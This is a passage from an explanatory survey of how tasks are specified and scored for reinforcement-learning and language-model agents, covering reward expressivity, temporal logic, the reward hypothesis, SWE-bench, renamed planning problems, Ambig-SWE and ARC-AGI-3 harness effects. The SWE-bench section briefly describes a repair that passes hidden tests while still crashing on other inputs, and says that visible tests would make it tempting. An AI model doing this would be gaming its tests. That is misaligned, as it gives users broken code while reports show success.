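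Abel and colleagues tested whether rewards could express random tasks in small environments, using 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the tasks. More tasks could be expressed under the looser criterion, and fewer could when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. These proportions don't show how often the problem arises in practice, because people rarely assign random sets of policies.

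In another experiment, a Q-learner moved on a grid with a goal and a fire, and 35 per cent of its moves slipped sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent had to choose the safe sideways action and rely on slips to make progress. With the reward from the algorithm, the agent quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, its final policy differed slightly from the acceptable ones, on average over 50 runs. The usual reward makes other policies optimal, so this difference was not a failure to learn.

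### The same reward in a different environment

A reward that expresses a task in one environment may not do so in another. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments while no single reward works in all of them. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an earlier example of a related problem in which only one probability changes.

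An agent must reach a goal without entering a bad state, such as bumping into a table. Action a₁ takes it through a bad state for one step and then to the goal, so it always fails. Action a₂ leads safely to the goal with probability 1 − p, and otherwise to another bad state where the agent stays forever. The agent should therefore choose a₂ whenever p is less than 1.

Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. The two actions are then worth

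a₁: 0.8 − r

a₂: 0.8(1 − p) − pr(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr.

The agent prefers a₂ if r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

| Slip probability p | Chance of success with a₂ | Values of r that make a₂ better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | Above 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 90% | Above 0.16 |
| 0.19 | 81% | Above 3.04 |
| 0.2 | 80% | None |
| 0.3 | 70% | Only below −0.48 |

Being trapped incurs five times the penalty of a single bump, so at p = 0.2 both actions have the same expected penalty. At higher values of p, increasing the penalty only makes a₂ look worse. At p = 0.3 the agent chooses a₂ only if bad states give it a bonus of more than 0.48 per step, and Littman and colleagues point out that rewarding an agent for bumping into things is bound to cause other problems. For a discount factor γ, the threshold is p = 1 − γ. If γ is 0.99, no positive penalty will make the agent choose a₂ once the slip probability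 reaches 1 per cent.

The reward measures the agent's expected time in bad states, while the task depends only on whether the agent ever enters one.

Littman and colleagues conclude that no reward function works at p = 0.3, but they assume the same penalty for every bad state. If Alice sets a penalty of 0.8 for the bad state on the way to the goal and none for the trap, a₂ is better for every p below 1. She can do this only if she knows which bad state is the trap. The reward would be wrong in an environment where the two states changed places, so it no longer expresses "avoid bad states" in general.

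### Adding memory to the state

Littman and colleagues address this problem by adding a variable to the state that records whether the agent has already entered a bad state, which lets the reward penalize only the first entry. Alice still has to know something about p, because a₂ is better only if the penalty r is greater than 0.8p/(1 − p), which is about 0.34 at p = 0.3 and 7.2 at p = 0.9.

In their full construction, entering a bad state makes the whole run a failure, and reaching the goal afterwards earns nothing. Action a₁ is then worth 0 and a₂ is worth 0.8(1 − p), which is positive for every p below 1. Alice no longer needs to include a penalty in the reward or know p. Littman and colleagues later write that the agent will take a₁ regardless of p, but they must mean a₂, since a₁ always passes through a bad state.

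They specify such tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing how states follow one another. It adds words such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The example task is "not bad until goal". The earlier task of taking coffee from the kitchen to the study becomes "eventually (kitchen and eventually study)".

A program can translate a formula like this into an automaton, a simple machine with a limited number of states that tracks the run. The coffee task needs three states: the robot has not been to the kitchen, it has been there, or it has gone on to the study. An automaton that also gives out rewards is called a reward machine. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that a reward machine stores enough of the past to make a history-dependent reward Markov, so standard learning algorithms can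 use it. In a house with three rooms, combining each room with each of the machine's three states gives up to nine states.

Memory also helps with average rewards, where the agent maximizes its long-run reward per step instead of a discounted total. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) describes a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. One visit doesn't change the average over an endless run, so a car that visits once and then stays at home gets the same average as one that never leaves. A reward machine can count the visits and give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is exactly one. The paper proves that a machine with limited memory is enough for every LTL task if the agent maximizes average reward.

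Memory is not always enough to express a task when rewards are discounted. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, when the transition probabilities are unknown, no general translation into discounted reward machines works for the tasks of reaching a state or avoiding one. Even with memory, discounting favours speed, as with the short, risky route in the previous section.

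### Why temporal-logic tasks can be impossible to learn

An LTL formula can express a task exactly even if an agent can't learn it. Suppose the task is to stay in a good state forever, and the agent has two actions. The first always keeps it there, and the second fails once in a million steps on average. Over an endless run, the chance of success is 1 if the agent always uses the first action and 0 if it always uses the second. But an agent that tries the second action a thousand times has about a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing no failure.

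Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that this limit is general. After a limited number of steps in an unknown environment, a learner can guarantee with high probability that its policy is nearly optimal only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run has succeeded. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter a bad state" do not. This gives testers another reason to set deadlines.

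Testers can also give the agent more information. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) describes earlier methods that require, for example, the smallest probability of any possible transition. If an agent is told that an unreliable action fails at least once in a hundred attempts on average, 459 attempts without a failure are enough to be 99 per cent confident that the action is reliable. The 2024 work on average rewards needs no such information, but it guarantees only that the agent approaches the best policy in the limit, so no finite amount of practice is certain to be enough.

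Littman and colleagues instead change the logic, so that each requirement has a fixed chance of expiring at every step. If "stay in the good state" has a 10 per cent chance of expiring per step, an action that fails once in a million steps satisfies it with a probability of about 0.99999. A small error about the environment then changes the estimated chance of success only slightly. However, this is a different task, because the agent usually has to stay in the good state for only about ten steps. Like discounting, it also favours faster routes, so an agent that has to reach the goal before the requirement expires may take a risky short route even if a safe one is available.

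### Moving the task into the environment

Adding memory to the state moves part of the task into the environment. Paul Dunne and colleagues proved that this is possible for every Boolean task, such as "visit the kitchen or the study, and never enter the bedroom". They add a "test" action and an "accept" state to the environment. When the agent takes the test action, the environment moves to "accept" only if the states visited during the run satisfy the original task, so the agent's task becomes reaching that single state.

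The construction works because the function τ in Wooldridge's definition of an environment takes the whole run as input, so τ in the new pair can check whatever the success predicate Ψ checked in the original. The construction therefore extends to tasks that depend on order, such as the coffee task, provided that a finite run is enough to decide success.

The formal definition of a pair therefore doesn't fix where the environment ends and the task begins. If testers converted every task in this way, all tasks would be "reach accept" and every difference between tests would count as a difference between environments. This would defeat the purpose of the pair, which is to let a tester change the task while keeping the environment the same.

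The conversion can also make a test easier or harder. In the car example, the agent can't observe whether it has met the conditions on time and energy, so a visible variable that recorded this would give it new information. If the variable is hidden, the environment becomes partially observable, and learning methods that assume a visible state may fail. The test action requires the agent to decide when it has finished, but if the run continues after an unsuccessful test, the agent can try the action after every step until it works. Testers should treat scores from before and after such a conversion as results from different task-environments.

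Keeping the task separate from the environment is often useful in practice. In *LTL-Transfer*, Liu, Shah and colleagues (2022) describe an environment without any reward and write each task as a separate LTL formula. A program combines the two only when the agent learns or acts. In a simulated world similar to Minecraft, their agent trained on 50 tasks and could then do more than 90 per cent of 500 new ones without further training. It reused skills from the old tasks, such as fetching an axe.

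Their examples also show how precise a task has to be. "Get the axe, then wood" allows the agent to walk through wood on the way to the axe, but "don't get wood until you have the axe" forbids this. When the agent had learned only to fetch each object separately, it didn't attempt the stricter task, because its route to the axe might have crossed the wood.

Someone still has to define what counts as "wood" or "axe" on each map. A formula can stay the same across environments, but its meaning depends on these labels, so part of the task remains in the description of the environment.

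### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing an expected total of rewards, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. Tasks without a Markov reward seem to refute it, but Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, argue that whether it holds depends on what counts as a goal.

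Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a set of preferences between runs, or between lotteries that give each run some probability. These preferences don't refer to the environment, which only determines which runs are possible, so the definition supports separating the task from the environment. They find it unsatisfying to define goals as policies, because an agent that is given a policy only has to carry it out, and intelligence should involve working out what to do.

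Their main theorem is that a Markov reward exists for a goal exactly when its preferences satisfy five axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries A and B, one is at least as good as the other |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of a third lottery C doesn't change which is better |
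| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step t before A and B multiplies the difference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 |

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They ensure that each run has a utility and that a lottery is worth the expected utility of its runs. The fifth allows someone to calculate this utility one step at a time. If step t comes before the rest of the run h, then

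u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Bowling and colleagues have also proved the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

The two-room task violates the fifth axiom. The robot should prefer green on the right after pressing red on the left, but red after pressing green. Under the axiom, a shared first step can weaken or remove a preference but can't reverse it, because γ(t) is never negative. The coffee task also violates the axiom, because a visit to the study is worthless on its own but valuable after a visit to the kitchen. Adding a variable for what the robot did earlier solves the problem in both cases.

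The slip example, in contrast, satisfies all five axioms. One solution sets γ(t) to 0 for a step in a bad state or at the goal and to 1 for every other step, with a single reward of 1 at the goal. A run is then worth 1 if the agent reaches the goal before any bad state, and 0 otherwise. This works for every slip probability and doesn't favour shorter routes. Littman and colleagues could not use this solution because their discount factor was fixed at 0.8, whereas Bowling and colleagues let it vary from step to step. The variable discount acts as a memory, because the product of the factors so far is 1 until the agent enters a bad state and 0 afterwards. A programmer can get the same effect by ending the run when the agent enters a bad state.

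This account does not cover some preferences between policies. Abel and colleagues give an example in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, but only one is acceptable. No reward can separate them, and neither can a tester who sees only the runs. Bowling and colleagues consider policies that produce the same runs equally good, so for them, accepting only one of the two is not a real goal.

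### Goals that break the axioms

The theorem reduces the question of whether a reward can express every goal to whether every reasonable goal satisfies the axioms. Goals with a limit on risk do not. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping its chance of a crash to at most 10 per cent. A fast route delivers 10 parcels on average with a 20 per cent chance of a crash, and a slow route delivers 6 with no risk, so the robot should take the slow route. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot goes out. The fast route then has a 10 per cent chance of a crash and delivers 5 parcels on average, compared with 3 for the slow one, so the robot should take the fast route. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and accept that such goals do not always fit their account.

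A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that goals which break the axioms are irrational. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) more cautiously recommends that researchers know what they give up when they write down a reward. Completeness excludes people who cannot compare two values, such as justice and mercy, and independence excludes some common attitudes to risk. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that open-ended evolution is a kind of goal-directed behaviour that the reward hypothesis was not meant to describe.

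Other ways of specifying tasks have limits too. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 of them. For each pair, it determines whether one can express, in every environment, every ordering of policies that the other can.

| Way of specifying a task | Something it cannot always express |
|---|---|
| Markov reward with a fixed discount | Use each button in exactly one room |
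| Reward machine with a fixed discount | Stay in a good state for ever, when any chance of leaving means certain failure |
| Average reward per step | Differences that occur only early in a run |
| LTL formula | Three degrees of success in an environment without chance |
| Any score for each run, averaged over runs | Succeed at least half the time, with no credit for doing better |

The last row applies to testers who require a minimum probability of success. If successful runs score higher than failed ones, an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time gets a higher average than one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, even if both meet the minimum. No reward for individual runs can give these two agents the same average and still give a lower one to an agent that succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The tester can apply this criterion when judging the agent, but can't convey it exactly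 through rewards.

Subramani and colleagues found no method that is both more expressive than all the others and easy to optimize with current techniques. They did not study in detail how hard each method is to optimize, but they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general.

Abel and Ho compare the choice to choosing between languages. They treat the reward as the form of a goal and the preferences between policies as its meaning, so two different rewards can mean the same thing. Potential-based shaping, for example, changes the reward values but not which policies are best. Markov rewards remain popular partly because their form suits efficient algorithms, which can compute a state's value from the values of the states that follow it. A tester who chooses a Markov reward for this reason should first check that it can express the task, since otherwise a low score may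 be due to the reward rather than the agent.

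## Instructions in words, and tests that leave the goal unstated

People usually give a language-model agent its task as an instruction in words. Words can describe almost any task, even one that no Markov reward can express, like "use each button in exactly one room". But they seldom describe a task completely. Testers sometimes add the scoring rule, such as a time limit or a penalty for wrong answers, but they rarely show the agent the exact tests that its work must pass.

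Three kinds of test differ in how much they leave out:

| Test | What the agent receives | What the judge uses in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Planning problem | The rules, the initial state and the goal | Nothing |
| Software repair | A written request and the existing code | Hidden tests |
| ARC-AGI-3 game | A picture, the possible actions and the instruction to win | The winning condition and a count of the agent's actions |

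When an agent fails one of these tests, experimenters can change only the message to find out whether the agent lacked the ability or the information.

### One repair, two tasks

SWE-bench, the benchmark of software repairs, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems with it. The agent receives one such report, called an issue, and the code as it was at the time of the report. The agent edits the code, and a program then runs unit tests on the result, which are short pieces of code that call a function and compare its answer with the expected one.

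The issue and the tests can define different tasks. Suppose a function calculates an average by dividing a sum by a count, and a user reports that it crashes when there are no numbers. The hidden tests check that the average of an empty list is 0 and that the average of 2 and 4 is 3. Here are four possible repairs:

| What the agent does | Does it fix the reported problem? | Does it pass the tests? |
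|---|---|---|
| Returns 0 for any empty input | Yes | Yes |
| Returns "no value" for any empty input | Yes | No |
| Returns 0 for an empty list but still crashes on other empty collections | No | Yes |
| Leaves the function alone | No | No |

The environment is the same in every row, but there are two success predicates. The tests require 0, but the agent has no way to know this. If it returns "no value", it fails without showing any weakness in programming, and many mathematicians would prefer its answer, since the average of no numbers is undefined.

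The tester could make the two tasks more alike by adding "it should return 0" to the issue. Showing the agent the tests would also tell it about the 0, but would make the third repair more tempting, because the agent could see that the tests don't check other collections. Testers therefore have a reason to hide the tests, but then the written request must include everything the tests require. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 issues that human reviewers considered clear enough to solve, with tests they considered valid.

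### Planning problems with meaningless names

In a planning problem, the agent gets the complete task, so experimenters can change the wording without removing any rule or goal. The usual example is Blocksworld, where a hand picks up blocks one at a time and stacks them in a given arrangement. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment that renamed Blocksworld's actions and facts. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and "the hand is empty" became "harmony". Another version used random letters and digits. A classical planner treats all these versions as the same problem because it ignores what the names mean and uses only each action's preconditions and effects.

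Early language models did much worse when the names in the problems were changed. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary Blocksworld problems. In results later added to *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, it solved 26 of 600 problems with misleading names and 12 of 600 with random ones. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 had mostly been matching patterns from its training, since changing the names should not affect reasoning from the rules.

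*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a model trained on planning problems, but not on renamed ones. None of its plans for renamed Blocksworld problems were valid. The model tended to ignore the new description and answer with actions from the original Blocksworld, such as picking up a block that the problem never mentioned. This version of the experiment also removed a hint, which could explain part of the failure. The original text explained that the aim was to arrange blocks into stacks, while the new one mentioned only playing with a set of objects.

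Newer models cope much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in a single problem. The paper's latest version includes models from 2026. Each model received the full problem in the planning language PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The models had no tools, and a validator checked every plan. A second version of the problems replaced all the names of actions, facts and objects with random strings.

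| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

A model's score on problems with ordinary names doesn't fully show how much it depends on those names. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 solved almost the same number of problems with ordinary names, but when the names changed, DeepSeek-R1's count fell by more than three times as much as Gemini's.

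Small differences in these results may be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of the 45 renamed Blocksworld problems but 35 of the ordinary ones, and random names are unlikely to have helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro's two scores differ by 14 problems, which may also be partly due to chance.

A model can also work out which familiar problem lies behind the random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it consistently recognized four of the eight domains from their structure. For example, it identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from the way objects moved on a grid. Its high score does not seem to depend on such recognition, because it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) similarly found that Gemini 3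 Pro still performed well, with plans close to the shortest possible, when Blocksworld was disguised as an abstract puzzle about graphs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro needed more reasoning without the familiar names, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Some of its failures may therefore be due to this limit, which is part of the test set-up.

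In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older and smaller model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing a larger share of the names each time.

| Names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The 40 problems were short, with solutions of at most 12 steps. The last two rows differ by a single problem, so only the overall decline is informative. Debnath and colleagues found that the model never declined to answer, so refusals don't explain the decline. Instead, the model wrote more actions that were malformed or impossible in the current state. The checker also rejected any action whose name was not in the renamed description, so a model that planned correctly but used an old name would have failed too.

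In experiments that keep the PDDL intact, the lower scores can't be due to missing information, because the file still contains every rule and the goal, and classical planners solve it exactly as before. The drop therefore shows a limit in the model's ability to work from definitions alone. A company that wants help with delivery routes will use ordinary names such as "truck", so the score with those names is a better guide to how well the model will do there. The renamed version is also needed in research on whether the model reasons from the stated rules.

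### Incomplete requests and the chance to ask

With software, experimenters can remove information that the agent really needs. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested six models on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified in three settings:

- Full: the agent gets the original issue.
- Hidden: the agent gets a shortened issue and can't ask questions.
- Interaction: the agent gets the shortened issue and must put questions to a simulated user who has the original.

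GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the shortened issues and also played the user. Its instructions were to answer only from the information it had been given, and otherwise to say it didn't know. The code and hidden tests were the same in all three settings, so only the message changed.

Every model did best with the full issue and worst with the shortened one, and asking questions recovered part of the difference. The model that gained most solved 74 per cent more issues with questions than without. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its full-issue result, compared with 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V2 and 54 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B.

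Judging by the absolute numbers, communication was probably not Llama's main problem, despite its low percentage. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report success rates separately for issues where the agent did and did not learn which files to change. Combining these rates gives an overall success rate for each model, and dividing that by the model's percentage above gives its approximate success rate with the full issue.

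| Model | Solved by asking questions | Solved with the full issue | Unsolved even with the full issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 69% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7% | 12% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 9% | 91% |

When Claude Sonnet 4 could ask questions, it left about 38 issues in 100 unsolved. With the full description it would have solved about eight more, so roughly a fifth of its failures came from information it had not obtained. Llama left about 95 unsolved, and the full description would have helped with only four of them, so its larger obstacle was the programming.

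These figures probably understate the effect of the missing information, because the simulated user also knew which files needed changing, a detail the original issue did not always include. An agent that asked could therefore learn something that agents in the Full setting had to find for themselves. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60 per cent of the issues where it obtained file locations and 38 per cent of the others. The agent chose when to ask, however, so the two groups of issues may also have differed in difficulty.

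Removing information from an issue also doesn't guarantee that the agent lacks it. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled the gaps in a shortened issue correctly from its own knowledge. SWE-bench uses public code, so a model may have seen the original issue or its solution during training. Claude Sonnet 4 instead explored the code at length and tried several solutions. A good score in the Hidden setting can therefore come from memory, persistence or a lucky guess.

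Asking for missing information is a separate ability. Without prompting, the models almost always went ahead with what they had, even when the issue had lost most of its content, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues made questions compulsory in their main experiment. In a separate test of whether models could tell complete issues from shortened ones, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did well, with accuracies of 89 and 84 per cent. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

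*Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied the same kind of software task, found that results often stopped improving or declined as agents asked more questions, while the burden on the user grew. A good question is about something that affects the solution and that the user can answer. In the example of the average, "What should the function return for an empty list?" meets both conditions. The agent should not ask the user "Which line causes the crash?", because it can find out by running the code.

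In the Hidden setting, the tester withholds information and prevents the agent from asking for it, so a failure there is weak evidence about the agent's ability. If the agent could have asked and didn't, the failure does show a weakness, though not one in programming. The shortened issues were also vaguer than most real ones, because GPT-4o had removed the error messages and pieces of code that users tend to include even when they write unclear issues.

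### ARC-AGI-3, a test without a stated goal

Some testers leave out the goal on purpose. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is the technical report on 135 small video games by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI competitions. The foundation does not explain the rules or goals to the people and AI systems that play the games.

The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action, or click on a cell. Nothing moves until it acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys or arrows, and the designers avoided conventions such as green for "go". They kept the games' names private because a name might reveal the goal. A player is supposed to need only basic ideas that people share, for example that objects persist, that things can fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue aims.

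Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. When the player meets the winning condition, the level ends and the next one begins. This change of level is the clearest evidence the player gets about the goal, and it comes only after a success, like the single reward at the end of the chain in an earlier section.

The short message to a language model begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and then explains how to submit an action. It doesn't specify what counts as winning or how the foundation calculates the score, which depends heavily on the number of actions the model takes.

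For each completed level, the score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. The minimum limits the credit for unusually fast solutions. According to the report's text, the most an agent can get for a level is 115 per cent, but the formula squares the limit as well and so allows 132 per cent.

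Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. An agent that completes only the first three levels, using twice the baseline number of actions on each, scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25/15, or 10 per cent, for the game. A game's score can't exceed the combined weight of the levels completed, which in this case is 40 per cent. To save money, the foundation stops a language model on any level where it has used five times the typical human number of actions. Completing the level after that point would have earned less than 4 per cent for that level anyway.

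The human baseline comes from members of the public who tried the games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, seeing it for the first time and without instructions. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people have solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. For each level, the baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it, so it describes a successful player rather than an average one.

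The designers also used programs to check that players were unlikely to complete levels by luck. They required that random actions complete a level less than once in 10,000 attempts, but accepted more frequent lucky wins on tutorial levels. Random play completes the first level of one game about once in 355 attempts.

### From below 1 per cent to 100 per cent

The first results, in March 2026, were very low. They come from a set of 55 private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models.

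| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The May score is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the later ones are from the results table on ARC Prize's website. By this measure, the best models went from almost complete failure to a perfect score in about eight months.

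Part of the increase came from a change in the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses with the same model and the same private games. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for its next turn. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations to fit within the model's limits. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. The adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

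With the adapter, the model's reasoning setting hardly mattered. Even at the lowest setting, "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent, far more than at the highest setting in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter to GPT-5.6's 7.8 per cent in the Standard harness. A fairer comparison uses the Standard harness for both, where Astra's 62.7 per cent is still a large improvement on 7.8. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, GPT-6.2 also used an adapter when it scored 100 per cent in November.

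In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring three times as high when it could retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Neither harness gives the model any information about the goal, so many of the failures in the Standard harness must have had a cause other than an inability to work out the goal, most likely poor memory. A player who discovers that touching a red square ends the level, but has forgotten it ten turns later, will look like a player who never discovered it.

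The gains from other harnesses are harder to interpret. The technical report describes one from Duke University that lets a model write programs to search its own history. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in one game, but in another the model scored 0 with and without it. The foundation took this as evidence that people had built their own strategies for certain games into the harness, and at first allowed no harness of this kind on its official leaderboard.

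*OPINE-World* (2026) shows how much such choices matter when the model stays the same. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.5 scored 22.2 per cent with one system and 84.3 per cent with another, which has the model write a program that predicts how the game will respond. These figures are not comparable with GPT-5.5's official 0.43 per cent, because the public games are easier and harness designers can study them first.

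Knowledge of particular games isn't necessary for a high score, though. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent entered in the foundation's competition. Its downloadable model ran on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, and it keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. It scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games, although its design was specific to this kind of game.

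The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has since rejected harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain information about its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for both the Standard harness and the adapters.

### A child and an IQ form

An agent may also know what a tester wants and do something else. Bieger and colleagues point out that putting a system in a task-environment does not guarantee that it will attempt the task, or even understand it. Their example is a child alone in a room with a multiple-choice IQ test. The child might answer the questions, tick the boxes that make the nicest pattern, or ignore the form.

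Suppose the form has 20 questions with four options each. A child who ticks the boxes in a zigzag will get about five right, the same as one who tries every question but has to guess. The tester can't tell these children apart by their total scores, but can see the zigzag on the form. Bieger and colleagues suggest offering an incentive for doing well, or looking at the behaviour to try to infer which task the system was attempting.

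They acknowledge a weakness in the second remedy. To infer a goal from behaviour, the tester usually has to assume that the system is fairly good at pursuing it. A child who wants to draw a zigzag but often misses the right box leaves a form that looks like guesswork. Ability and motivation both affect the result, so it is hard to estimate one without assuming something about the other.

Incentives can also create a task that the tester did not intend. The ARC Prize Foundation paid its human players at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. A few skipped quickly through the games, giving up on hard ones to look for easier ones. This was a sensible way to earn bonuses, but it made their results a poor measure of whether they could solve a hard game. The foundation excluded these sessions from its analysis and attributed the behaviour to a misunderstanding of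 the payments.

Leaving them out was reasonable, but it affects the comparison with AI. The human baseline now includes only people who made an effort, while every attempt by a language model counts, whatever the model was trying to do. The instruction to win makes a model likely to attempt the task, but it can't ensure that the model tries to win in few actions. A model that deliberately explored a whole level before finishing it would lose points for the extra actions, even though it was never told to limit them.

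Testers can sometimes check for a lack of effort directly, as Debnath and colleagues did by counting refusals. In games, testers can study the moves. ARC Prize read 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 together with the models' written reasoning. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) provides recordings of people saying what they are thinking as they play ARC-AGI-3. If a player says "I think I have to collect the blue ones" and then collects them all without winning, the player pursued the wrong goal well but would still score zero for that level.

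### Whether working out the task is part of the ability

Researchers disagree about whether a test of ability should include finding out what the task is. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks it should. Its technical report lists goal-setting alongside exploration, modelling and planning as the parts of intelligence it wants to measure. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had already named "goal acquisition" among the new abilities the games would require.

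Several arguments support the foundation's position. Outside tests, people often receive vague requests or none at all, and an assistant who can work out what is wanted is more useful than one who needs a complete specification for every job. If a tester supplies the goal, the agent gets credit for working out something that a person has already worked out for it. The comparison with people is also fair in this respect, since the human players had no instructions either.

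Bieger and colleagues define a task by its criteria alone, and the case for stating the goal starts from this definition. On this view, the winning condition is the task, and keeping it secret is one of many choices about what to tell the system. An engineer testing whether a robot can weld a seam would tell it which seam to weld, because if the robot guessed wrong, the engineer would learn nothing about how well it welds.

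When a test leaves the goal unstated, what it measures depends on whether the environment contains clues to the goal. The earlier example of 20 lamps with one secret pattern contains none, so it would measure patience and luck. In ARC-AGI-3, a player can notice that one shape matches an outline elsewhere on the screen and try moving it there. The human results show that such clues exist, since at least two people in ten completed each game, while random play almost never did. But the clues help only players who find the same things suggestive as the designers do, so an agent that reasons well but has different expectations might fail.

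The two sides also use "setting a goal" in different senses. ARC Prize has described its games as rewarding "the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear". But the designers of each game fixed its one winning condition in advance, and a player who invents a different aim, such as turning the whole screen blue, gets no points for it. The games therefore test whether an agent can discover someone else's goal. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) treats inventing goals and inferring someone else's as separate abilities. "Autotelic" agents choose their own goals and practise them, but the standard ones can't learn from a teacher. Other agents try to infer what a teacher wants from what the teacher does.

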